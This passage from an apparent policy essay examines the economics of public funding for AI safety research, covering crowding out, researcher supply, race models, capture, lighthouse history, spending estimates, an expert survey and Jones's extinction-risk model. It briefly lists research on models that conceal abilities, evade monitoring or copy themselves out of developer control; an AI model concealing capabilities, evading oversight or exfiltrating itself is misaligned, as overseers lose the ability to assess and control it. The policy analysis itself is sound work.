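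(*s* × *v* + *w*) ⁄ (*v* + *w*)

where *s* is the donor's share of the tax, *v* measures how quickly its other uses of money become more valuable as it gives more away, and *w* measures how quickly research becomes less valuable as the total grows. If *v* and *w* are equal, a donor that pays the whole tax cuts its gift by a dollar, and one that pays almost none of it cuts its gift by about 50 cents.

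If *v* is zero, the donor cuts its gift by the full dollar even if it pays no tax. A large foundation with many causes may be close to this case. If it funds every project above a fixed standard and the government takes over one of its AI safety grants, the foundation can spend the money on malaria instead. The world may be better off, but AI safety research has no more funding than before. The fact that most taxpayers aren't donors therefore only partly answers the objection.

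A stronger answer is that the model describes real donors badly. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni 1988) showed that the model predicts almost nobody gives to charity in a large population. *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods* (Bernheim 1986) found that the assumption that donors care only about the total has "untenable implications". *Impure altruism and donations to public goods* (Andreoni 1990) assumed instead that people get some satisfaction, or "warm glow", from giving, in which case public money displaces only part of their gifts. Andreoni found such incomplete crowding out in a laboratory test.

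How much public funding adds depends on how private donors respond to it. According to *Andreoni-Mcguire Algorithm and the Limits of Warm-Glow Giving*, crowding out in a large economy is complete if every donor would stop giving once others supplied enough, and zero if a sizeable share of people would never stop. Foundations that look for neglected projects seem more likely to stop than people who give to a local hospital every year.

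Other models allow more extreme results. Barbieri and Malueg find that a public dollar can displace more than a dollar of gifts when donors have private information. Chung (2024), in *Differentiated Public Goods*, finds that public money can attract private giving if the goods that donors support differ from one another. Theory alone therefore cannot show whether public funding raises or lowers private giving, or by how much.

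A government can also reduce the problem by subsidising gifts. Suppose it refunds half of every gift and taxes the two donors equally to cover the cost. An extra dollar of research then costs a donor 75 cents, made up of 50 cents after the refund and 25 cents in tax. Each donor raises its gift from $30 million to $36 million, so total research rises from $60 million to $72 million, even though the donors pay for the whole subsidy. Andreoni and Bergstrom prove that a higher subsidy rate always increases the total in this arrangement. If the government instead set each donor's tax in advance and spent on research whatever revenue remained after the subsidies, small taxes and subsidies would again leave the total unchanged.

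### Too few researchers

Even if private donors give as much as before, public money may raise pay without buying much more research. Austan Goolsbee made this argument in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998). Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of scientists rises only slightly when pay does. Using American wage data, he estimated that conventional calculations of what public research spending achieves might be 30% to 50% too high.

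The size of the problem depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage increase in the number of researchers when pay rises by 1%. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 3% budget increase brings roughly 1% more researchers and 2% higher pay.

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers who each earn $300,000 a year, and a new public programme adds $150 million a year to its $300 million payroll.

| Elasticity of supply | New salary | Researchers | Cost of each additional researcher |
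|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $393,000 | 1,145 | $1.04 million |
| 1 | $367,000 | 1,225 | $0.67 million |
| 3 | $332,000 | 1,355 | $0.42 million |

In the first row, the government employs about 380 researchers. But the other employers have about 240 fewer than before, because their $300 million now has to cover higher salaries.

Some of those 240 may have moved from an AI company to an independent institute. Their move doesn't increase the total amount of research, but the company no longer controls what they study or publish, which is one of the programme's aims. A count of new researchers would not include this gain.

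The supply of researchers also tends to become more elastic over time. Higher pay can attract people from neighbouring fields, and a security engineer could probably start useful work on AI safety long before a new student finished a doctorate. Someone deciding whether to spend four years retraining will want to know whether the jobs will still exist afterwards, so a programme with an early end date may attract fewer new researchers for the same money.

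Training grants address the shortage directly. Paul Romer argued in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* (2000) that American policy had concentrated on demand and neglected supply. If training a researcher costs $200,000, the government could train 145 people for $29 million and employ them at the old salary for $43.5 million a year. That is less than half the amount in the first row of the table for the same increase. The saving disappears if the graduates take jobs building more capable models. Supervising trainees also takes experienced researchers' time.

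AI systems that do research could make the shortage matter less, because a funder can buy more computing time without waiting for new researchers to be trained. Suppose AI does the work that makes up four-fifths of each project's cost, at a fixed price, and people do the rest. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same 50% budget increase would then buy about 31% more research, compared with 14% in the first row of the table. Research would still be limited by the supply of people who can choose good questions and check the results.

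Independent researchers would also become dependent on the companies they study if those companies own the most useful research systems, because the companies would set the price and terms of access. The companies can also use the same systems to speed up their own work on capabilities, so cheaper research would not necessarily help safety catch up.

### Better safeguards and faster development

People sometimes respond to better protection by taking more risks, which economists call risk compensation. In a 1975 paper, Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to mandatory safety equipment by driving more dangerously. AI developers could do something similar. Askell and colleagues mention that a company might limit the speed of its self-driving vehicles to make them safer. If public research produced better brakes, the company could raise the limit and leave the risk of a crash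 unchanged.

In models of technology races, such as Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), competitors can trade safety against their chance of winning. The race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman is a simple way to see when compensation would matter. In the earlier example, one of two teams led by 0.2 and chose a safety level of 0.4, which meant a 60% chance of disaster. A higher level would have let the other team win by being less careful.

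Suppose public research now gives both teams an extra 0.1 of safety without slowing them down. The follower still has the same reason to undercut any leader whose total safety exceeds 0.4, so the leader reduces its own effort to 0.3. This risk compensation cancels the whole gain, and the chance of disaster remains 60%.

A larger contribution from publicly funded research would do some good. If the research provided 0.3 of safety, the follower would have at least that much even if it made no effort of its own. The leader could then choose a total safety level of almost 0.5 and still win, and the chance of disaster would fall to about 50%.

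Research that makes precautions faster, such as by shortening a test from a month to a day, works much better in this model. If such research halves the delay that each unit of safety causes, the follower has to give up twice as much safety to overtake the leader. The leader can then choose a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%. A public funder worried about a close race would therefore have reason to favour work that makes careful development faster.

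Subsidies can also reduce safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers that divide their spending between safety and performance. When the developers are alike, more expensive computing power increases safety if and only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does. Under that condition, giving every developer cheap computing power would reduce safety. In the model, subsidizing one developer typically increases safety if that developer is much more cautious than the others, but often reduces it if the developer is only somewhat more cautious. These results concern developers in a race, so they are a weaker objection to giving computing time to independent researchers.

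Compensation probably would not usually be complete. In a 2003 study of American seat belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that greater seat belt use reduced deaths, with no significant sign that drivers became more reckless. Compensation also depends on a close race with a large prize. Askell and colleagues note that in a race without a finish line, a leader has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows. A legal minimum standard could also help if officials raised it as new research made safety easier to achieve.

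Public help might weaken companies' own efforts even without a race. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists "charity hazard" as one of the things that distort companies' decisions, because the prospect of a government bailout or subsidy limits what a company stands to lose. Similarly, a developer that expects a public institute to find its model's faults for free may do less to find them itself. The government could make the developer's own testing a condition of the public test, but it would then have to check the quality of that testing.

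### Safety research that improves capabilities

A safety finding may help developers build more powerful systems. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual example. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique at OpenAI, argued in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that its effect on the pace of AI development had been modest and that later safety work needed it.

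In the race model, a useful finding might add no safety. If a publication halves the delay caused by safety precautions but also helps the follower cut the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.1, the leader's safety stays at 0.4, because the closer race cancels the benefit of the shorter delay.

The safety-washing that Blomquist and colleagues warn about can also happen by accident. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared scores on safety tests with general capability across dozens of models and found that many safety scores rose with capability. A funder that rewarded higher scores might therefore just be paying for more capable models. It could instead ask whether a method improves safety among models of similar capability.

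Public money for safety work that improves companies' products is the most likely to replace private money and to speed up capabilities, so a public funder has reason to fund other safety work first. But a blanket ban on research that might improve capabilities would be too strict, because it could exclude most attempts to understand how models work.

### Political control and capture

Governments choose what to fund, and they may avoid research that would embarrass them or a favoured industry. A new administration can also change an institute's purpose, as happened to the US AI Safety Institute. Officials can steer research without anyone falsifying a result. They can decline to renew a contract, and researchers who expect this will propose less controversial topics.

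Developers can influence public research too. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) explains why industries often succeed in steering the agencies that oversee them. Each company has a lot to gain, while the cost to each taxpayer is too small to notice. AI developers also control access to their models, employ many of the experts who could judge grant applications, and may later hire the researchers.

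Delay can make regulatory capture more likely. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) describes a model by Steven Callander in which policymakers race to learn enough to regulate a new industry before it becomes powerful enough to shape the rules. Public research could speed up this learning, but a programme that took ten years to produce findings might deliver them too late to act on.

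The endowed research institution that Wallsten proposes would remove one source of influence. It would have about 14 resident scholars, cost about $12 million a year, and be located away from political capitals. It would study the incentives of companies and governments, so it would not need access to proprietary models. But without that access, it couldn't do the also necessary work of finding out whether a particular model evades monitoring.

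Demsetz's comparison applies here too, because a developer has more control over research it pays for itself than over research paid for by a government it lobbies. Splitting public money among several funders would make it harder for one minister or company to suppress a topic, though it would lead to some duplication. Long grants protect researchers from political pressure, but they also protect a programme that developers have already captured.

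### Kealey's case against public science

Terence Kealey, a British biochemist, objects to public funding of science altogether. In *The Economic Laws of Scientific Research* (1996), he argued that Britain industrialised with very little government money for science, while France spent much more and fell behind. He also claimed that each pound of public research money displaces more than a pound of private money. If he is right, a public programme for AI safety would reduce the total amount of research.

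In *Modelling Science as a Contribution Good* (2014), Kealey and Martin Ricketts challenge the theory behind public funding. They argue that scientists must do their own research before they can make good use of other people's. Someone who contributes nothing therefore gets little from published science, and free riding is less attractive than Nelson and Arrow supposed. There is some evidence that copying is expensive. In a 1981 study of 48 new products, Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner found that imitating a product cost, on average, about 65% of what it had cost to develop.

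Kealey and Ricketts's argument probably describes AI companies quite well. A developer without a skilled safety team could make little use of a rival's paper on monitoring AI agents, and publishing its own research may help it recruit one. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect more voluntary research and sharing among developers than a simple public-goods model predicts.

Kealey and Ricketts's argument gives much less reason to expect private funding for research that mainly protects outsiders. A person whose bank account is safer because a company fixed its AI agents doesn't need to understand the research to benefit from it, and has no laboratory with which to contribute. In the five-developer example, the argument might give a reason to expect private funding for the $10 million study, but not for the $30 million one.

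The historical argument is weaker. Britain and France differed in their coal supplies, wages and politics as well as their science budgets, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of public funding. Economic growth is also a poor measure of safety research, because preventing a disaster doesn't show up as a gain in national income. Studies of actual grants can test Kealey's claim that public money displaces more than it supplies.

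### What lighthouses show

Economists once used lighthouses as their standard example of something that only a government could provide. Ronald Coase's *The Lighthouse in Economics* (1974) found instead that private individuals had built and run many English lighthouses, with the Crown's permission, and had made money from port dues. In 1820, private owners ran 22 lighthouses in England and Wales, and Trinity House, the official lighthouse authority, ran 24. By 1842, Trinity House had bought out the last private owners.

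Private supply of a public good can still depend on government, though some opponents of public spending conclude that it makes government unnecessary. In *The Lessons of the Lighthouse* (1993), David Van Zandt argued that the owners of private lighthouses relied on the state to grant them the right to collect dues, set the rates and enforce payment. Shipowners had little choice but to pay. Élodie Bertrand's *The Coasean Analysis of Lighthouse Financing* (2006) went further and questioned whether the lighthouses were really private and whether they worked well.

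Rosolino Candela and Vincent Geloso found a better example for the private side in *The Lightship in Economics* (2018). A privately owned lightship, an anchored ship that carries a warning light, began operating in the Thames estuary in 1731. According to Candela and Geloso, it made a profit without government help in collecting payment. They also argue that Trinity House then obstructed private lightships, which would make this a case of government failure.

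The lightship shows that private supply of a public good can sometimes work without compulsion, and that a public body may get in its way. But the captains who paid for it were protecting their own ships, whereas an AI developer would have to pay for the safety of strangers.

At most of the lighthouses, though, private owners supplied the light and the state made ships pay. In an equivalent arrangement for AI, a private laboratory would do the research and the government would require developers to pay a fee before selling their models. The government could then stop funding the research, but it would have to keep enforcing the fee.

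## Current spending and estimates of how much would be justified

A government would have to decide how much to raise for safety research, whether it charged developers a fee or used general taxation. It could start by comparing current spending with the amount that would be justified, though nobody knows either figure well.

### How much money there is

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) puts global AI safety spending in 2024 at just over $100 million. ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, so the title means that spending should be more than a thousand times higher.) The figure is weak evidence because it is second-hand and comes from a pseudonymous forum post, written with the help of AI, that does not specify whose spending is included.

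At the $300,000 salary in the earlier example, $100 million would pay about 330 researchers and leave nothing for computers. That seems too little to include the leading developers' own safety teams, so the figure is probably mostly grants to outsiders. Developers don't generally publish what they spend on safety, and it isn't obvious what should count as safety spending. For example, an accountant could include all the cost of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or none of it.

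Spending by individual grant programmes is easier to establish. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Coefficient Giving gave $25 million for work on testing AI agents with realistic tasks. In April 2025, Coefficient Giving closed a call for proposals across 21 research topics. It wanted to spend $40 million on the call, about 40% of the supposed world total for 2024.

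The developers' joint fund, the AI Safety Fund, is smaller. Their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, announced it in October 2023 with a little over $10 million, some of it from philanthropists. Schmidt Sciences, a charity founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, announced about $10 million of safety grants in early 2025.

Some donors have promised far more. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", without saying how much would go to each. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but not specifically to AI safety. If even a small part of this money went to safety research, it would far exceed the 2024 figure. But not all of it would pay for independent research, because a study of OpenAI's models would not count as independent if OpenAI's foundation chose the question.

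Public spending on AI research is much larger than any of these grant programmes, but most of it is unrelated to safety. *Innovation Lightbulb*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts US federal spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025. A national commission had recommended $16 billion for that year. Private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, although that includes much besides research.

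FAS's *Trust Issues*, an older analysis of the National Science Foundation's AI grants, gives some idea of the share that went to related subjects. About 6% went to robustness (keeping a system reliable when conditions change or someone attacks it), 5% to privacy, and 2% each to fairness and interpretability (the study of how models reach their outputs). If the same shares applied to the whole $3.3 billion, the US government would be spending about $500 million a year on these subjects, five times the supposed world total for AI safety.

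The two figures must be measuring different things. People could cite the first to show that safety was neglected or the second to show that it was well funded. A sunset condition based on total spending would invite the same dispute, with people's grants at stake.

### What researchers publish

Counting papers avoids some of the accounting problems. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, used software to sort research articles by subject and found that about 2% of the AI articles published between 2017 and 2022, roughly 30,000, were about safety.

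Such a count gives a short conference paper the same weight as an experiment that used a year of computing time. It also gives little information about the companies. The survey by Delaney and Guest covered only 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. The worldwide count could therefore double without the public learning any more from the developers of the most advanced models.

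The research gaps that Delaney and Guest found, such as the risks of many AI systems interacting, are a better guide for a public funder than the 2% figure. They suggest where an extra grant is least likely to duplicate work a company would have done anyway. The companies' most popular subjects included human feedback and the inner workings of models, both of which can help to improve a product.

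### What experts would buy with $10 million

A low total is a reason to spend more only if there is useful work to fund. To ask researchers about this, O'Brien and colleagues consulted about 15 experts, listed 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, and invited 515 people to rate them. Most of those people had written papers on the listed subjects. Only 53 took part, between December 2024 and March 2025, and each rated about five areas in their own field.

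Respondents used a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) to judge two statements about each area:

- **Importance:** solving its main problems, and using the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion of economic damage.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million of extra funding over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

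O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied the two averages to get a score for "promise", with a maximum of 25. These are some of the areas that experts considered important:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3–4 |
| Testing whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3 |
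| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Finding abilities that tests miss or that models conceal | 4.38 | 4.25 | 16 |
| Security of systems with many agents | 4.57 | 4.00 | 6–7 |
| Securing the AI supply chain | 4.57 | 3.00 | 6–7 |
| Controlling access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Preventing models from copying themselves out of a developer's control | 4.00 | 2.75 | 4 |

The exact ranking deserves little weight. Forecasting came first because all three people who rated its importance gave it a 5. If one had given it a 4, it would have come third. O'Brien and colleagues also say that all 15 areas on their list of the most promising averaged at least 4 on both scales, but two scored below 4 for tractability. The results for monitoring agents and finding hidden abilities are more reliable because more people rated them.

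All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area highly on both scales. This is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the respondents were specialists judging whether their own speciality deserved more money.

Respondents thought the problems in the bottom three rows of the table were important but did not expect $10 million to do much about them. Most of the areas with the largest gaps between the two scores concerned computer security. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years for this kind of work. A public funder that could commit money for longer than most donors would have an advantage here, unless a sunset forced it to make short grants.

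The survey did not ask which areas were neglected. O'Brien and colleagues call tests for dangerous capabilities "undercapitalized", but the evidence for that is weak. Of the 31 respondents who favoured such work, five wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of money for the best researchers. Research on interactions between AI agents is probably the best candidate for work that is both important and neglected. Every area in that category ranked in the top 30, and the subject is also one of the gaps that Delaney and Guest found.

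Hidden abilities are another plausible candidate. O'Brien and colleagues point out that developers may want to understate what a model can do to satisfy regulators, which gives them a reason not to search thoroughly for such abilities. Anthropic has nevertheless published research on the problem, so companies have not ignored it.

Some respondents had reservations about how a funder should spend the money. One worried that better forecasts of new abilities would also help developers build more capable systems, and suggested giving independent researchers and academic laboratories access to the latest models. Others noted that tools for monitoring AI agents resemble tools for surveillance, and wanted any monitoring kept outside the government's direct control. A public programme could address that concern by paying for the tools without running them.

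The survey also implies a rough budget. Giving $10 million to each of the 15 most promising areas over two years would cost $75 million a year, and funding all 105 areas at the same rate would cost $525 million a year. Both figures assume that every project could hire staff at current salaries, which is doubtful because researchers are scarce.

### Jones's estimate of the right total

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) asked how much it would be worth paying to make human extinction less likely, rather than how much research projects would cost.

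He began with the value of a statistical life, which governments use to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use a figure of about $10 million. By the same reasoning, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

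Jones compared this with the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. His point was that people had accepted a large cost to reduce a risk of similar size, not that 4% was the right amount.

His model turns this into an annual budget. Society spends a fraction *s* of its GDP on reducing the risk each year for *T* years. At the end of that period, either everyone dies or the danger has passed. The probability of extinction is

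(1 − φ) × δ + φ × δ × (1 − ξ)^(*s* × *T*)

where δ (delta) is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ (phi) is the share of it that money could remove, and ξ (xi) is the fraction of that removable part that spending one full year's GDP would eliminate.

In the baseline, δ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and *T* is ten years. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year, or about 1.6 years' worth of GDP over the ten years. This spending removes two-thirds of the removable risk and reduces the total risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones finds the best level by weighing the reduction in risk against the lost consumption, and he gives no value to future generations.

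### When the money works less well

Jones had no data on how far spending would reduce the risk, so he tried different values of ξ.

| Removable risk eliminated by one year's GDP | Best spending, per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% of GDP | 0.57% |
| 50% | 15.8% of GDP | 0.67% |
| 20% | 7.2% of GDP | 0.93% |
| 10% | Nothing | 1% |

Justified spending is lower in the first row than in the second because highly effective research solves most of the problem for less money. Further down the table, it falls quickly. At 20% the equation still gives 7.2% of GDP, but by about 15% it gives zero, because even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety.

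The justified amount also falls to zero if spending could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, or if the initial risk were 0.1%. So a funder who considers extinction a serious possibility can still conclude that it should spend nothing if it believes spending would barely reduce the risk.

To allow for this uncertainty, Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn values, including a starting risk between 0% and 2%. Justified spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. Raising the upper limit on the starting risk to 10% increased the average to 20.7% and cut the share of runs with zero spending to 12.8%.

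### A check on the baseline

These percentages look much too high by Jones's own standards. Spending 15.8% of GDP comes to about $13,400 per person each year, or $134,000 over ten years. In return, each person's risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point. If a life is worth $10 million, that reduction is worth about $33,000, a quarter of what it would cost.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of a life in years of consumption. His equation includes the safety gained from all ten years of spending, but this is compared with the cost of only one year.

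Counting the full cost reduces the best level of spending in the baseline to zero. That level rises to about 1.4% of GDP a year if spending a year's GDP would eliminate 90% of the removable risk instead of 50%. Jones also considers a case in which society gives some weight to a future population as large as today's, and there counting the full cost lowers the best level from 29.5% to about 2.7%.

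A higher starting risk can still justify very large sums. With a 5% risk and the other baseline assumptions unchanged, the corrected answer is about 8% of GDP a year. A 5% risk is at or below the median estimate in a survey Jones cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which was 5% or 10% depending on the question.

Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026) quotes Jones as saying that even a 1% risk would justify "economically large and meaningful" action. The corrected baseline does not support this. It might still be true if the first few billion dollars were unusually well spent. Jones's formula does not allow for this, because it assumes that the first dollar removes only slightly more risk than the trillionth.

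Comparisons between Jones's percentages and current spending have further problems. DT Next, an Indian newspaper, reported a spending figure equal to 0.03% of what Jones said could be justified. Impatient_Longtermist calculated that the United States alone should spend between 3,000 and 15,000 times the 2024 world total, after converting 1% to 8% of GDP into $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year. (The upper figure should be about $2.3 trillion.)

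Even with the right arithmetic, such comparisons measure one kind of spending against the total cost of reducing the risk. Jones's total can include the cost of anything that lowers the risk, such as tighter security or slower deployment, and lost output like that of the pandemic. The $100 million probably covers little besides research and related grants. Funding all 105 areas in the expert survey would cost less than 0.2% of the lowest of these targets, so research alone could not use the rest.

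One commenter on the forum post also objected that some charities in poor countries save a life for about $5,000, one 2,000th of the $10 million in Jones's calculation. A project can therefore pass his test and still save far fewer lives than the same money would if given to those charities. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was addressing American policymakers, who normally value American lives in this way. That fairly describes how agencies work, but it means the estimate is more useful to a finance ministry than to a philanthropist who can spend money anywhere.

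### From a total to a public budget

Even a correct estimate of total spending would not show how much of it a government should pay. Jones's model has a single decision-maker representing all of society. It does not include companies, donors or taxpayers, so it cannot show how to divide the spending among them. Jones notes at the end that the actions of AI laboratories have large externalities and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research, but he leaves the question open.

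The same total spending can require a very large public programme or a very small one, depending on how the government brings it about. Suppose the right total is $10 billion a year and companies and donors would spend $4 billion by themselves, leaving a gap of $6 billion. If the government pays for the work directly, and each public dollar displaces 25 cents of private money, it needs a budget of $8 billion. If it instead requires developers to take $6 billion worth of extra precautions, it needs only enough money to enforce the rule.

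A total also doesn't show who learns from the research. A developer's confidential tests would count towards Jones's figure if they reduced the risk.

In Jones's model, spending stops after *T* years because the danger has passed, whether or not a private payer has appeared. This reason for ending a programme differs from the proposal's, and is perhaps better for research into temporary dangers. It would not suit an incident database, which people will need for as long as AI systems have accidents.

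In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. A third of the $3.3 billion federal budget would be about $1.1 billion a year, twice the cost of funding every area in the expert survey at the survey's rate.

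The rule's advantage is that safety spending grows automatically with AI research. But a fixed share doesn't depend on how useful the next project would be, and it encourages safety-washing. Also, a government that did little AI research because companies were already doing so much would be required to fund very little safety research, even though the need for it might be greater.

### Working backwards from the cost

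When a programme's effectiveness is uncertain, an analyst can ask how much it would have to achieve to be worth its cost. *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* uses this method, called break-even analysis. According to Society Speaks' summary, *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), the study examines whether such an investment could be justified across a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

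As a rough example, suppose a research programme costs $10 billion in total. The United States has about 340 million people, and at $10 million each their lives are worth $3,400 trillion. The programme would therefore break even if it reduced the probability of everyone dying by about 1 in 340,000.

The required effect depends heavily on which harm the programme prevents:

| What the $10 billion would have to achieve | Break-even point |
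|---|---|
| Make the death of the whole US population less likely | By 1 in 340,000 |
| Make a disaster costing $1 trillion less likely | By 1 percentage point |
| Raise US GDP for one year, for instance because businesses trust AI more | By about 0.03% |

These effects can be added together. A programme that reduced the chance of the population's extinction by 1 in 680,000, and of the $1 trillion disaster by half a percentage point, would also break even. Someone who dismisses the risk of extinction could still support the programme for its other benefits, so the method is useful when people disagree about the risks.

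Break-even points can be harder to reach than they look. A $10 billion programme would need to reduce the risk by 1 in 340,000 to break even, but on Jones's baseline assumptions it would reduce it by only about 1 in 800,000, less than half of that. If its first projects were three times as effective as those assumptions imply, it would comfortably break even. O'Brien and colleagues' respondents expected measurable progress from much smaller sums, which is some reason for optimism about the first projects, though progress in a research area is very different from a measured fall in risk.

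Passing the test also doesn't make a programme the best use of the money. A rule requiring developers to secure their models might achieve the same reduction at a lower cost to the public, and a government would have to analyse both to find out.

No reviewer could observe whether the probability of extinction had fallen by 1 in 340,000, so a review five years into a programme would have to measure other things, such as whether the grants led to research that would not have happened otherwise and whether anybody used the results.

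## Evidence from other fields on research grants and paid assessors

To tell whether a grant produced extra research, a reviewer has to estimate what the recipient would have done without it. Most AI safety grants are too recent for such an estimate, but economists have tried to make one for medical, energy and defence research. Researchers in other fields have also studied whether an assessor's findings depend on who pays, and whether publishing the findings protects anyone.

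### Estimating what a grant changed

Comparing everyone who received a grant with everyone who didn't usually overstates the programme's effect, because agencies try to pick the best applicants, who would have achieved more anyway. Asking the winners isn't much more reliable, because a company that hopes for another grant has little reason to admit that it did not need the last one. In *The R&D Boondoggle*, Wallsten complained that official evaluations of a US grant programme surveyed only the winning companies.

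A **cutoff design**, which economists call regression discontinuity, compares applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it. Suppose an agency ranks 100 proposals and has money for 30. The applicants ranked 26 to 30 are probably about as good as those ranked 31 to 35. If these five winners later publish six papers each and the five losers publish five each, the grant's effect is about one paper per applicant. Comparing all 30 winners with all 70 losers might have shown a gap of four or five papers.

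Cutoff designs fail if somebody can move a favoured applicant across the cutoff, and at many agencies the staff can overrule the ranking. For this reason, *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, a study of a US training programme for medical researchers, concludes that these designs do not suit many science-funding programmes. In that programme, reviewers' scores predicted who would have a successful independent career better than the staff's choices did.

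A cutoff design also measures only what happens to applicants near the line while the programme continues, whereas a sunset ends the whole programme. One rejected applicant can often find another funder, but several hundred who lose their grants in the same month may not. A small effect at the cutoff is therefore weak evidence that closing the programme would do little damage.

Where there is no usable funding cutoff, economists look for an **instrumental variable**, something that changes the amount of public money but has no other connection with the recipients' prospects. One example is a war that raises the defence research budget. A randomised trial is more convincing, because the researcher decides who gets the money and can rule out other explanations. Wallsten suggested that agencies randomly fund a few rejected proposals and refuse a few approved ones. He expected policymakers to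 dismiss this as unrealistic, although they require randomised trials for new drugs.

### Medical research

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for more research than any other funder in the world. *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) examined every application for the NIH's standard research grant between 1980 and 2000. A grant of about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%.

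Jacob and Lefgren's explanation for this apparently very high cost per paper is that the market for research funding is competitive, and applicants who lose an NIH grant find money elsewhere. Their study therefore compares researchers who had an NIH grant with researchers who often had a different one. It also doesn't count the papers that go unwritten because a foundation that funds a rejected applicant has less money for somebody else.

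AI safety researchers who are refused a public grant might turn to a philanthropic funder or take a job with a developer. The grant adds little if most of them would find philanthropic funding. If most would join a developer instead, the grant may add few papers, but it keeps the researchers independent.

A more recent British study also found no increase in publications. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (2026) compared successful and unsuccessful applicants for early-career awards, using statistical weights to make the two groups more alike. The winners were cited no more often than the losers, but they later brought in much more research money. Weighting can correct only for recorded differences, so unrecorded ones may explain part of the income gap. The result is still worrying for anyone drafting a sunset condition, because grant recipients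 who attract plenty of outside money can make a field look as if it is becoming self-supporting, even if the public grants have added no research.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, studied how NIH funding affected drug and biotechnology companies. They divided the funding into about 14,000 research areas, each a combination of disease, scientific approach and year, such as 1995 cancer research on how cells signal to each other.

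Each NIH institute funds applications in order of rank until its money runs out. Azoulay and colleagues treated success among applications within 25 places of each institute's cutoff as luck. If ten of these applications belonged to one research area, five would succeed on average. If seven did, the area would receive two unexpected grants, worth about $3.2 million at the average grant size, for reasons unrelated to its promise. The researchers used these unexpected grants to estimate how extra public money affected companies' patents.

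An additional $10 million led to 2.7 more private patents, with a wide margin of error from about zero to a little over five. A simpler calculation that did not rely on windfalls gave a more precise estimate of 3.6. More than half of the additional patents concerned diseases other than the one the money was meant for, so a funder that judged each grant only by its stated topic would have missed much of the benefit.

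Azoulay and colleagues also tested for crowding out, in which companies patent ideas from NIH research while cutting back their own. They counted all private patents in each scientific area, including those that did not cite NIH work. If public research had fully displaced private research, the total would have stayed the same. Instead, it rose by slightly more than the number of patents that cited NIH work. This is good evidence against complete crowding out, but it doesn't show that companies spent as much as before. They may have patented more while spending less because public science made their research more productive.

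The additional patents were worth about $30 million for each $10 million of NIH money, according to a rough estimate based on stock market values, though Azoulay and colleagues think this is probably an upper bound. The benefits also came slowly, with only a fifth of the grants awarded between 1980 and 1985 contributing to a patent within ten years. A programme with a five-year sunset would have come up for renewal long before most of its results were visible.

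### Grants to small companies

The Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) requires large US research agencies to set aside part of their outside research budgets for small companies. A company first applies for a Phase 1 award to test an idea, and winners can then apply for a larger Phase 2 award to develop it. Economists have reached very different conclusions about whether the programme adds any research.

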